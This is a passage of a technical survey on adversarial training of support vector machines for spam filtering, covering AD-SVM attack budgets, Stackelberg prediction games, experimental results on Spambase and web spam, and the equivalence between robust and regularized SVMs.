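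Multiplying a feature by a constant has no such effect, because it scales the gap and the denominator equally. The model therefore suits quantities with a natural zero, such as credit card purchase amounts. A thief who spends \$200 instead of \$1,000 gives up the same proportion of the money in any currency. The model suits temperatures less well. A reading of 20°C with a target of 10°C has a relative gap of 0.33, but converting both to kelvins reduces it to below 0.02.

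At $C_\delta=1$, a feature can't move if its value and target have opposite signs or if either is zero. The zero case is a serious problem for word counts, because the opponent can't add a word that the email lacks or reduce the count of a word that the target lacks. In the toy example, this rules out both useful moves, so the damage is zero. If all features record only presence or absence and the target is a real email, no feature can move, and AD-SVM becomes an ordinary SVM.

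Spammers commonly add new words to their emails. In a test on Spambase, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*) added one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam email. The share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed rose from 19% to 50%.

A smaller $C_\delta$ makes such additions possible, but using the centroid as the target still limits them. If 2% of legitimate emails contain the word "agenda" once, its value in the centroid is 0.02. The opponent can raise the word's count in a spam email from 0 to at most 0.02, whereas a real spammer would add the whole word.

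Standardizing the data, a common step before SVM training, makes the problem at $C_\delta=1$ worse. It subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the overall mean becomes zero. If the two classes have different means for a feature, one class mean is then negative and the other positive. With the centroid as the target, the attacker can't move that feature in a malicious point with a typical value, only in one whose value is already on the legitimate side of the mean.

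Tuning $C_\xi$ doesn't help, because it multiplies a permitted share that is already zero. This may explain why AD-SVM barely improved on the ordinary SVM when Zhou and colleagues tested it on artificial data spread around zero. With $C_\delta=1$, they varied $C_\xi$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and the two accuracies always stayed within about half a percentage point of each other. They say the improvement was small because the classes overlap. But free-range training on the same kind of data clearly improved accuracy under moderate attacks, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

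A simple remedy is to set $C_\delta=0$ and tune only $C_\xi$, which permits the same share of every gap regardless of where the feature's zero point is. Another is to divide the gap by the feature's range instead of by $|x_{ij}|+|x^t_{ij}|$. The permitted share would still shrink as the target gets farther away, but shifting or rescaling the feature would not change it.

### Stackelberg prediction games

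Both AD-SVM budgets let the attacker change data without penalty up to a limit and allow no changes beyond it. Zhou and colleagues describe $C_\delta$ in terms of lost malicious value, but this lost value affects only the limit, not the attacker's objective. Kantarcioglu and Xi point out that such a model implies that, within the limits, the attacker's benefit grows in proportion to the learner's loss.

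The alternative is to charge the opponent for every change. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, do this with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds after seeing it. The learner leads by fixing the weights. The follower is the data generator, a single player that represents all senders of email, legitimate ones included. It chooses altered points $\dot x_i$ to minimize

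$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\ell(w\cdot\dot x_i)+\frac{\rho}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\|\dot x_i-x_i\|_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the follower's loss from a high spam score, $c_i$ is the importance of email $i$, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for making changes. The learner minimizes its own loss on the altered points plus a penalty on $w$.

One optimization problem now sits inside another, and such bilevel problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer therefore assume that features can take any value and that $\ell$ is convex and differentiable. Setting the gradient of the follower's cost to zero then gives

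$$\dot x_i=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n c_i}{\rho}\,\ell'(w\cdot\dot x_i)$$

Every point moves along the weight vector, as in the worst $\ell_2$ attack, and its score changes by $\tau_i\|w\|_2^2$. The follower's response therefore reduces to one number, $\tau_i$, per email. The learner minimizes its cost over $w$ and all the $\tau_i$ together, with the equations for $\tau_i$ as constraints. This problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer use sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of quadratic approximations and may stop at a local optimum, a risk AD-SVM avoids because its program is convex.

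The follower's goal depends on the loss $\ell$. With a linear loss, $\ell(z)=z$, and equal importance for all emails, the follower lowers every score by $\|w\|_2^2/\rho$. A learner with a free offset $b$ could cancel this by raising $b$ by the same amount, and would keep the weights of an ordinary SVM. Brückner and Scheffer's classifier has no separate offset, and they show that the game is then equivalent to an SVM that requires a larger margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

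A logistic loss, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, is more realistic because the follower gains little from lowering a score that is already low. With $\rho=5$, the toy spam email's score falls by 1.05 and the newsletter's by 0.41, while a legitimate email with a score of −3 would fall by only 0.06. Under the linear loss, all three would fall by 1.45. The logistic loss avoids much of the unnecessary damage that Li and Vorobeychik criticize in the hinge loss. But features can take any value, so the newsletter's count of "pills" falls below zero.

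In the third version, the follower's loss is the negative of the learner's. Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty on changes with a limit on how far each point can move, which again gives a min-max problem with a budget.

### Results on email spam

Brückner and Scheffer tested the games on four email collections of between 75,000 and 170,000 messages each. They trained every method on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000, tested it on the later mail in chronological order, and repeated this 20 times. They compared the methods by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged emails that are spam. The table counts the test periods in which each game did significantly better or worse than another method. Nash logistic regression is their earlier model, in which both players move at the same time.

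| Follower's loss | Wins : losses against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 50 : 8 | 29 : 0 | 2 : 57 |
| Linear | 54 : 6 | 48 : 6 | 17 : 33 |
| Logistic | 69 : 6 | 57 : 5 | 16 : 14 |

The logistic version did best, and the worst-case version did worst of the three, which supports the view that a spammer's goals are not the exact opposite of the filter's. But the logistic game barely beat the model with simultaneous moves, so the results give little evidence about whether it matters that the spammer sees the filter first.

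The test mail was real, which makes the results more convincing than a simulated attack would. But its senders had never encountered these filters, and email also changes for reasons unrelated to spam filtering. On the collection that covered only three months, most methods did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer also varied the number of training emails on a representative collection. There, the advantage of the game-based methods shrank as that number grew, and they took considerably longer to train than the ordinary methods.

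The game also produced a difference between the classes, which AD-SVM has to assume. At $\rho=64$, the logistic follower added about 7 words to each spam email and deleted about 9, while legitimate emails stayed almost unchanged. Brückner and Scheffer allowed changes to legitimate mail, but its senders had little to gain from them because the filter already let most of it through.

For squared losses, later work removed the risk of local optima. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, consider a follower who wants the prediction for point $i$ to be $z_i$ and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. The best response moves the prediction from $w\cdot x_i$ to

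$$\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\gamma}$$

The prediction after the attack is a weighted average of the original prediction and the one the attacker wants, and larger model weights bring it closer to the attacker's target. A change of variables turns the learner's problem into least squares on the unit sphere, which is not convex but can be solved to global optimality. On sparse synthetic data with 30,000 features and 15,000 points, an algorithm based on this form took 0.7 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for an earlier convex formulation. The result doesn't carry over to the hinge or logistic loss.

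### What each approach assumes about the opponent

A hard cap requires an estimate of how far the attacker can go and, in the restrained model, of where it is heading, but no assumption about its motives or competence. A Stackelberg game requires the follower's loss and the penalty for changing the data. Kantarcioglu and Xi add in *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security* that the game's solution applies only if the attacker is rational and knows the classifier. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that a defender can know an attacker's costs and options precisely, since attackers try to hide them. They propose a Bayesian analysis that treats the attacker's behavior as uncertain.

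The order of moves is also an assumption. In Kantarcioglu and Xi's game, the adversary moves first and the learner responds. Brückner and Scheffer object that a learner who already knows how the data will change faces only an ordinary training problem. Kantarcioglu and Xi use their game to judge which features will stay useful in the long run. In an example with three features, the best feature at equilibrium had an error of 13%, compared with 16% for the one that was most expensive to alter and 23% for the one that separated the classes best before the attack.

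People may also respond less rationally than the game predicts. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, describe two errors this can cause, using loan applicants as one example. If a bank raises its threshold because it expects applicants to inflate their figures, it rejects qualified applicants who don't. If applicants exaggerate more than a rational person would, some unqualified ones get through. A hard cap prevents the second error as long as the exaggeration stays within the cap, but it makes the first error more likely.

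The two approaches are closer when the opponent's gain is bounded. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies people who gain a fixed amount from a favorable decision and incur a cost that grows with the norm of the change. Nobody makes a change that costs more than the decision is worth, so nobody moves farther than some maximum distance $u_*$. The score can therefore change by at most $u_*\|w\|_*$, which is also the largest change possible under a norm budget of $u_*$.

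Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also prove that using the wrong cost can severely reduce accuracy in the worst case. For any two such costs that weight the features differently, they construct data on which each cost has a perfect classifier, but every classifier that is perfect under one cost is wrong half the time under the other. They chose this data to maximize the harm, so a typical error in the cost may do much less. They propose minimizing the worst-case loss over a set of plausible costs, which still requires guessing the limits of the cost but not its exact form.

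When there are several types of attacker, a single cap or cost may fit none of them well. The 2019 survey by Zhou and colleagues describes a nested game in which the learner first solves a separate Stackelberg game for each type. It then picks one of the resulting classifiers at random for each prediction, using probabilities from a second game against all the types. This requires a list of possible types, but not knowledge of which one is attacking.

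## How the two adversarial SVMs performed, and how to set their budgets

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions of AD-SVM on two artificial data sets and two collections of real spam. The artificial points have two features, and each class comes from its own normal distribution. The classes lie far apart in the first set and overlap in the second. All results on artificial data are averages over 100 runs.

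The two real datasets are Spambase, with 4,601 emails, and a web spam collection of 350,000 pages. Each web page is represented by a vector of how often each byte value occurs in it, scaled to length 1. Zhou and colleagues set aside half of each dataset for testing, trained on small samples of the other half (about 230 emails or 3,500 pages), and averaged the results over 10 runs. They compared AD-SVM with an ordinary SVM and with a one-class SVM, which learns the region one class occupies and assigns everything outside it to the other.

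### Accuracy under a simulated attack

The training data contained no attacks. At test time, Zhou and colleagues paired each malicious point $x$ with a random legitimate test point $x^-$ and moved it a fraction $f$ of the way there:

$$x+f\,(x^- - x)$$

With a linear classifier, the new score is $1-f$ times the old score plus $f$ times the score of $x^-$. In the toy spam filter, the spam email scores 2 and the newsletter scores −0.5. Moving the email halfway to the newsletter gives a score of 0.75, so the filter still catches it. The email gets past the filter only if $f$ exceeds 0.8.

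The table gives accuracy in percent. For each version of AD-SVM, it shows the setting with the highest accuracy at $f=0.5$. Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary SVM once alongside each version, so the table gives two figures for the ordinary SVM, the first from the free-range runs.

| Data | Classifier | No attack | $f=0.3$ | $f=0.5$ | $f=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | SVM | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 75.1 / 74.8 | 50.2 / 50.1 |
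| | Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 64.1 |
| | Restrained, $C_\delta=0.5$ | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 75.8 |
| Overlapping | SVM | 93.2 / 93.0 | 85.9 / 85.6 | 71.5 / 71.4 | 57.5 / 57.4 |
| | Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | 85.9 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 68.7 |
| | Restrained, $C_\xi=0.5$ | 93.5 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| Spambase | SVM | 88.1 / 88.4 | 80.9 / 81.2 | 74.2 / 76.1 | 68.0 / 68.6 |
| | Free-range, $C_f=0.7$ | 85.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
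| | Restrained, $C_\delta=0.5$ | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| Web spam | SVM | 87.4 / 87.1 | 76.9 / 76.9 | 64.4 / 65.9 | 53.4 / 51.2 |
| | Free-range, $C_f=0.3$ | 76.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 64.3 |
| | Restrained, $C_\xi=0.7$ | 84.1 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 66.3 |

The SVM scores 75% on the well-separated data because its boundary runs about midway between the classes, and an attack with $f=0.5$ moves the malicious points to about the same place. Half of them end up on the wrong side, while all the legitimate points stay on the right one. AD-SVM puts the boundary closer to the legitimate class. The gap between the classes is wide enough that this doesn't reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

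Spambase gave the best results on real data. The ordinary SVM lost 12 to 14 percentage points when the spam was moved halfway to legitimate mail, but either version of AD-SVM lost only 2 or 3. The restrained version's lead of 0.8 points at $f=0.5$ is weak evidence that it is better, because the two figures for the ordinary SVM on the same test differ by 1.9 points. Zhou and colleagues report averages without a measure of spread.

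The two versions differ more on web spam. Restrained training with $C_\xi=0.3$ had 87.0% accuracy without an attack, compared with 87.1% for the SVM, and was 9 points better than the SVM at $f=0.5$. Free-range training lost 6 points without an attack even at its mildest setting, $C_f=0.1$, and 11 points at $C_f=0.3$.

The one-class SVM was usually the worst of the four. On the well-separated data at $f=0.5$, it labeled every malicious point as legitimate, so it had probably learned the region of the malicious class, which the moved points had left. A one-class SVM trained on the legitimate class would have been a harder baseline, since points halfway between two distant classes lie outside the legitimate region too.

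### How sensitive each version is to its settings

Zhou and colleagues conclude that restrained training is more robust than free-range training over a wide range of settings. Their results on web spam support this. Across the five settings they tried, accuracy without an attack ranged from 82.2% to 87.3% for restrained training and from 60.6% to 81.4% for free-range training.

The 60.6% arises when oversized budgets make AD-SVM give every page the same label. On the artificial data, where the classes are equal in size, the same failure gave a constant 50% at $C_f=0.9$, and as early as 0.7 on the overlapping set. *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, 2012), a follow-up by three of the four researchers, helps to confirm that AD-SVM flagged every web page as spam. In its experiments, an ordinary SVM's error on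 the same collection levels off at 60.61% under strong attacks, as it would if the SVM let every page through.

At $C_f=0.5$, accuracy on web spam rose from 61.7% to 65.8% as $f$ increased from 0.5 to 0.7, although a stronger attack should not normally help the defender. Training at this budget probably came close to setting the weights to zero, so small differences between the training samples could produce very different classifiers.

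On Spambase, however, free-range training was less sensitive to its setting under attack than restrained training. At $f=0.5$, its accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 84.1% at all five settings, while restrained training ranged from 76.6% to 84.9%.

The choice of settings also made restrained training look steadier on web spam. Zhou and colleagues varied $C_\xi$ there but fixed $C_\delta$ at 1, which excludes the strongest restrained attacks. When they lowered $C_\delta$ to 0.1 on the well-separated data, accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 87.8%.

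They also write that restrained training "suffers no loss when there are no attacks" on web spam. This is true for $C_\xi$ up to about 0.3, but the loss is 1.6 points at 0.5 and 4.9 points at 0.9. On Spambase, the strongest restrained setting lost 4.8 points. On the overlapping data, restrained training barely differed from the SVM, while free-range training gained 9 points at $f=0.5$ but lost 7 points without an attack.

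### False alarms and missed spam

Accuracy gives equal weight to false positives (legitimate email marked as spam) and false negatives (spam marked as legitimate). The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes Spambase, calls false positives "very undesirable" and notes that a filter with none would let 20–25% of the spam through. Zhou and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately, but their results for $f=1$ allow an estimate of each.

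At $f=1$, every malicious test point becomes a copy of a random legitimate one. No classifier can tell the copies from the originals, so it flags the same share $p$ of both classes. If a share $\pi$ of the data is spam, the accuracy is

$$\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p)$$

With equal classes this is 50% for any $p$, which is the accuracy every method got on the artificial data. With unequal classes, the accuracy determines $p$, the false alarm rate. Spambase contains 1,813 spam and 2,788 legitimate emails according to OpenML, a public collection of data sets, so $\pi$ is 0.394. The ordinary SVM's accuracy of 58.6% at $f=1$ then implies that it flagged about 9% of legitimate mail. The attack doesn't change legitimate points, so the false alarm rate is the same at every $f$, and the accuracy at each other $f$ determines the share of spam caught.

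| Data | Classifier | Legitimate items flagged | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, $f=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | SVM | 9% | 84% | 49% |
| | Free-range, $C_f=0.7$ | 7% | 74% | 70% |
| Web spam | SVM | 16% | 89% | 54% |
| | Restrained, $C_\xi=0.3$ | 24% | 94% | 74% |
| | Restrained, $C_\xi=0.7$ | 34% | 96% | 85% |

The Spambase estimates could be off by a few points, because the share of spam in the test half may differ slightly from 39.4%.

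With no attack on the web spam data, restrained training with $C_\xi=0.7$ was only 3 points less accurate than the ordinary SVM, but it flagged twice as many legitimate pages. Accuracy fell so little because most of the pages are spam and the classifier also caught more of them. On Spambase, AD-SVM flagged no more legitimate mail than the SVM but missed more unaltered spam. The class sizes may explain the difference, since a larger budget makes the classifier favour the more frequent class, which is spam in the web collection and legitimate mail in Spambase.

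Kantarcioglu and Xi illustrate the same tradeoff with an artificial example, in which AD-SVM blocks more malicious points than the SVM but misclassifies a few legitimate ones. They advise placing the boundary close to the legitimate class, but not so close that false alarms become too frequent. AD-SVM's objective has no separate penalty for false alarms, and Zhou and colleagues list different penalties for different errors as future work.

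### How demanding the test was

Zhou and colleagues made the simulated attack different from both attack models to avoid biasing the results, but it is closer to the restrained model. Under a linear classifier, moving a point towards random legitimate points changes its score on average by as much as moving it towards their centroid, which is the target in restrained training. The test therefore favors the restrained version to some extent.

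The test is mild for free-range training. If the legitimate point lies within the feature ranges, a free-range opponent with $C_f=f$ can move a fraction $f$ of the way towards it, but this is usually far from the worst attack available. At $f=0.5$, this move lowers the toy email's score to 0.75, while the worst free-range attack with $C_f=0.5$ lowers it to −1.

The simulated spammer also ignores the classifier. It picks a legitimate email at random and moves towards it in every feature, even where this raises the spam score. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) instead explicitly models the attacker's goals and knowledge, states each attack as an optimization problem and solves it by gradient descent. This makes the attack as strong as the method can make it against the classifier being tested.

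The figures in the first table are therefore only upper limits on robust accuracy, which is the accuracy after the worst permitted perturbation of each input. For example, free-range training with $C_f=0.7$ classified 84.1% of Spambase correctly at $f=0.5$, so its robust accuracy under a free-range budget of 0.5 is at most 84.1% and may be much lower. Computing the exact value would have required no search, because the closed form gives each email's score after the worst attack.

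The strength of the SVM baseline is also uncertain. In the follow-up with relevance vector machines, an SVM trained on half as many Spambase emails misclassified 36% of the test emails at $f=0.1$, while the SVM in the AD-SVM experiments misclassified only 19% at $f=0.3$. The smaller sample and added random noise seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Neither paper gives the SVM's kernel (the function that measures similarity between points) or the constant $C$, and a poor choice of either can make an SVM perform much worse than it could. The follow-up did not test AD-SVM.

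### A later comparison on images

In *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021), Wu, Hu and Gu tested free-range AD-SVM against four attacks developed for neural networks. They trained it with $C_f = 0.1$ to distinguish cars from trucks in small photographs, and handwritten 0s from 4s. Two of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The third searched for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth used only the classifier's confidence.

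AD-SVM did better than an undefended kernel machine in three of the eight comparisons. On the photographs, its accuracy was 73.7% without an attack, 70.0% under the sign method and 60.4% under projected gradient descent. The kernel machine's accuracies were 75.7%, 65.1% and 63.3%. Training AD-SVM on the photographs with a general-purpose solver took about 11 hours, compared with less than 20 minutes for the kernel machine.

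These results are weak evidence about whether AD-SVM's training helps, because Wu and colleagues did not include an undefended linear SVM. A kernel machine can draw curved boundaries, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from that of the boundary's shape. The attacks also seem to have been weaker than the worst possible for AD-SVM. When the change to each pixel is limited, an attack that follows the signs of the weights is optimal against a linear classifier, so projected gradient descent can at best match it. Yet projected gradient descent lowered accuracy by about 10 points more than the sign method on the photographs, while on the digits AD-SVM's accuracy was higher under projected gradient descent (98.8%) than without an attack (98.4%).

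### Choosing the budget

Zhou and colleagues recommend $C_f\le0.3$ for free-range training, and $C_\delta\le0.5$ or $C_\xi\ge0.5$ for restrained training. Their own results show that these ranges are only a rough guide. On Spambase at $f=0.7$, free-range training had an accuracy of 77.2% with $C_f=0.3$ and 81.4% with $C_f=0.7$, which is outside the recommended range. The range for $C_\delta$ includes 0.1, the setting that lowered accuracy by 12 points on the well-separated data.

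They also describe a procedure for setting the budget. Domain experts suggest plausible attacks, and cross-validation under those attacks gives a starting value. The user then gradually strengthens the budget and stops just before performance deteriorates. They don't say whether to measure performance with or without an attack, which makes a large difference. Without an attack, accuracy on web spam has dropped by 6 points at $C_f=0.1$, so the rule would allow hardly any free-range budget. It would also stop restrained training at a $C_\xi$ of about 0.3, below the recommended minimum.

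Ordinary cross-validation on unaltered data has the same problem. It tends to select a budget close to zero, since a stronger budget rarely improves accuracy when nobody attacks. The user has to decide how often to expect attacks and how strong they will be. On web spam, restrained training with $C_\xi=0.5$ loses 1.6 points of accuracy without an attack and gains 11.3 points at $f=0.5$. If all attacks had that strength, restrained training would be more accurate on average than the SVM if spammers attacked more than about 12% of the time. For free-range training with $C_f=0.1$, the threshold is about 42%. Both calculations treat false alarms and missed spam as equally bad, so giving false alarms more weight would raise the thresholds on this collection.

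Experts may find it easier to list realistic edits than to name a value of $C_f$. The user can then compute how much each edit lowers the scores of known spam and choose the smallest $C_f$ whose worst-case damage is at least as large as these drops. If a spammer adds "meeting" once, the toy filter needs $C_f=0.25$, as in the earlier example. Training with this budget changes the weights and therefore the damage from each edit, so the user has to repeat the check on the new classifier.

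## One budget shared by all training points, and the link to regularization

Both versions of AD-SVM have per-point budgets, which the opponent may spend in full on every malicious point. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the opponent a single total $c$ to divide among all $n$ training points:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|\delta_i\|\le c$$

They proved that if no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

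$$\max_{\sum\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\bigr)\;=\;\sum_i\max(0,\ 1-m_i)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of point $i$ before the attack. The right-hand side is an SVM with weight decay, which has the norm outside the sum instead of inside each point's loss. Many people who train a regularized SVM are therefore preparing for this opponent without knowing it.

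### The two halves of the proof

The first half finds an attack that does this much damage. Since the data is not separable, every classifier gets at least one point wrong. The opponent uses the whole budget on that point and reduces its margin by $c\|w\|_*$. The point's hinge loss was already positive, so it rises by the same amount. The losses of the other points don't change.

The second half shows that no division of the budget does better. Suppose the opponent uses $\varepsilon_i$ of the budget on point $i$. That point's margin falls by at most $\varepsilon_i\|w\|_*$, and a hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The total loss therefore rises by at most $\sum_i\varepsilon_i\|w\|_*$, which is at most $c\|w\|_*$.

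In the toy spam filter, the spam email has a margin of 2 and the newsletter a margin of 0.5. With an $\ell_1$ budget of $c=1$, the opponent can add or remove one word in one email, and the dual norm is 2, the weight of "pills". Removing "pills" from the spam email lowers its margin to 0 but raises the loss by only 1, because the loss stays at 0 until the margin drops below 1. Adding "pills" to the newsletter, which a real spammer couldn't do, raises its loss from 0.5 to 2.5, the full increase of 2 given by the theorem. For a given classifier, the proof requires only one point with a margin of 1 or less, and that point can be correctly classified, as the newsletter was.

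The theorem also covers an opponent who must use the whole budget on a single training point of its choice. The worst-case loss is the same as when the opponent can divide the budget freely among the points, and it is also the same for any opponent whose options lie between these two.

An ordinary SVM has the penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ instead of $c\|w\|_2$. Xu and colleagues note that the two give the same classifiers if the constants match. Comparing the gradients at the solution $w^*$ shows which constants match:

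$$c=\frac{\|w^*\|_2}{C}$$

An SVM trained with $C=1$ whose weight vector has length 3 is thus the best classifier against an opponent who can move the training points by a total Euclidean distance of 3. With 1,000 points, that averages 0.003 per point.

### Why separable data breaks the equality

With $w=1$, $b=0$ and $c=0.5$, a positive point at $+2$ and a negative one at $-2$ both have margin 2. If the opponent uses the whole budget on one point, that point's margin falls to 1.5 and its hinge loss stays at zero, even though the penalty $c\|w\|_*$ is 0.5. The second half of the proof doesn't depend on separability, so the penalty is still an upper bound on the loss the attack can add.

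The exact damage is also easy to find. The total loss is a convex function of the amounts spent on the points, so it is largest when everything goes to a single point. If all margins are above 1, the best target is the point with the smallest margin $m_{\min}$, and the worst-case loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-m_{\min}+c\,\|w\|_*\bigr)$$

In the example, training with the norm penalty gives $w=0.5$. Both margins are then exactly 1, and the attack causes a loss of 0.25. Any $w$ of at least 2/3 avoids this loss. The decision boundary is at zero in either case, so here the solutions differ only in the scale of the weights.

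### Which budget is more pessimistic

Xu and colleagues call per-point budgets overly conservative. To cover every way of dividing a shared total of $c$ among $n$ training points, a per-point budget has to allow $c$ at each point, which adds up to $nc$. The coefficient of the norm can then be $n$ times as large. They were considering noise, which rarely pushes every point in its most harmful direction at once. They also cite earlier experiments in which SVMs with a norm penalty often outperformed per-point robust SVMs under neutral noise.

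The comparison reverses if both opponents have the same total budget instead of the same limit per point. An opponent with a shared budget of $n\varepsilon$ is at least as strong as one that can move each of $n$ points by up to $\varepsilon$, because it can make all the same moves. If the budget averages one word per email over 1,000 emails, the opponent with the shared budget can put all 1,000 words into a single email.

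A shared budget is the wrong model for evasion at either size. Adding "meeting" to one spam email doesn't use up anything the spammer needs for the next one, and the software that edits one message can edit them all. Xu and colleagues mention spammers among their reasons for studying robust training, but their budget fits noisy measurements better. Demontis and colleagues use this theorem to support their infinity-norm SVM, but the attacker in their tests altered every malicious sample, so a shared budget doesn't fit there either. The earlier bound on the damage to each sample explains their results better.

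When the disturbances are noise, the theorem suggests several ways to choose the penalty without cross-validation. If the distribution of the noise is known, $c$ can be the total that the noise stays below with, say, 95% probability. If only a rough prior for the total is available, the prior's mean is the right value for $c$, because the worst-case loss grows linearly with $c$. Xu and colleagues also propose splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The size and direction of the differences between the halves then suggest a budget and a norm.

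They used the same idea to explain why regularized SVMs work on new data that nobody has tampered with. Their proof divides the input space into small cells and pairs each new point with a training point of the same label in the same cell. If paired points are at most a distance $c$ apart, the average loss on the paired new points is at most the average training loss plus $c\|w\|_2$. The share of unpaired points goes to zero as the training set grows, but getting close to zero can take an enormous amount of data. With 10 features between 0 and 1 and $c=0.5$, there are about 565 million cells, counting both labels. The inequality in the proof gives no information about whether 90% of the points are paired until there are more than 300 billion training points.

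### Distributionally robust SVMs

A distributionally robust SVM minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions close to the training data. The usual measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, worked out the SVM for all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data. If inputs can take any value and labels are fixed, the problem becomes

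$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_i\max(0,\ 1-m_i)+\rho\,\|w\|_*$$

This is the norm-regularized SVM again, with $\rho$ equal to $c/n$. (They leave out the offset $b$.)

Replacing the budget with a penalty on movement explains the result. Suppose the opponent maximizes the hinge loss minus $\lambda$ per unit of distance moved. Moving a point by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most $\|w\|_*$. If $\lambda$ is below $\|w\|_*$, the opponent can gain without limit by moving points far enough, and if $\lambda$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, no move helps. By duality, the worst-case loss is the loss without movement plus the budget times the smallest $\lambda$ at which no move helps, which is $\|w\|_*$.

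No separability condition appears here, because the opponent can split a training point and move only part of it. In the example with points at $\pm2$, the shared budget of 0.5 corresponds to $\rho=0.25$. Moving a whole point by 0.5 causes no loss. But the opponent can instead take a tenth of the point, which is 5% of the data, and move it by 5. That part's margin falls to −3 and its loss is 4, so the average loss is 0.2. Moving a hundredth of the point by 50 gives 0.245. As the part shrinks and moves farther, the average loss approaches $\rho\|w\|_*=0.25$. The worst case is therefore a vanishing share of the data moved so far that no email or image could match it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues can rule this out by restricting features to known ranges. Their program then needs extra variables for the distance from each point to the ends of the ranges, much as AD-SVM's does.

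They also let the opponent flip labels at a cost of $\kappa$ per flip. The loss of point $i$ is then the larger of

$$\max(0,\ 1-m_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,\ 1+m_i)-\kappa\lambda,\qquad\text{with }\lambda\ge\|w\|_*$$

The second expression grows with the margin, so it penalizes the classifier for being too confident about labels that may be wrong. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider the assumption of exact labels untenable in most applications. This is a good argument about annotation errors, but a spam email is still spam after the spammer edits it, so a model of evasion should keep labels fixed.

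They trained linear classifiers on 500 MNIST images to distinguish 1 from 7, 3 from 8 and 4 from 9, and averaged the results over 100 random training sets. Allowing labels to flip at a cost of $\kappa=0.25$ gave the highest accuracy at every radius. The best accuracy was only slightly above that of the SVM with fixed labels, but accuracy stayed near its best over a much wider range of $\rho$, which makes $\rho$ easier to choose. For kernel versions with all settings chosen by cross-validation, allowing label flips raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points over fixed labels.

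On ten smaller data sets, they report a consistent advantage in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank positive points above negative ones. The individual gains were small. On the Australian data set, the distributionally robust SVM scored between 92.0 and 92.3 depending on the norm, compared with 91.5 to 92.0 for the regularized SVM and 91.6 for an SVM without a penalty. The standard deviations were 2 to 3 points. None of these experiments included attacks on the test data, so they show better generalization from few examples but not resistance to evasion.

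*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) uses the version of this SVM with fixed labels as an example in a study of contaminated training data. It shows that if the inputs have bounded second moments in every direction, a learner can cap the length of $w$ with a small increase in hinge loss.

### Counting errors instead of hinge loss

A spammer wants to cause errors rather than raise the hinge loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also compute the worst error rate of a fixed classifier over all distributions within $\rho$, which takes only a linear program. With fixed labels, the opponent moves the points nearest to the boundary first, since they have the least distance to travel. Suppose a classifier gets four points right, at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the boundary, and $\rho=0.5$, which gives a total budget of 2. Moving the first two points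 to the boundary uses 1.5. The remaining 0.5 is enough to move a quarter of the third point's probability mass, so the worst error rate is $2.25/4$, or about 56%. An opponent who can't split points can cause only two errors out of four.

In the dual of this linear program, a misclassified point adds 1 to the loss, and a correctly classified point adds less the farther it is from the boundary, down to zero. This is the ramp loss, a hinge loss with a cap. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved in 2023 that distributionally robust linear classification is equivalent to minimizing a regularized ramp loss, and connected this to robustness against outliers. The cap addresses Li and Vorobeychik's objection that the hinge loss keeps growing after a spam email has reached the inbox. But the ramp loss is not convex,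 so training can get stuck in a local minimum.

### From a shared budget to per-point budgets

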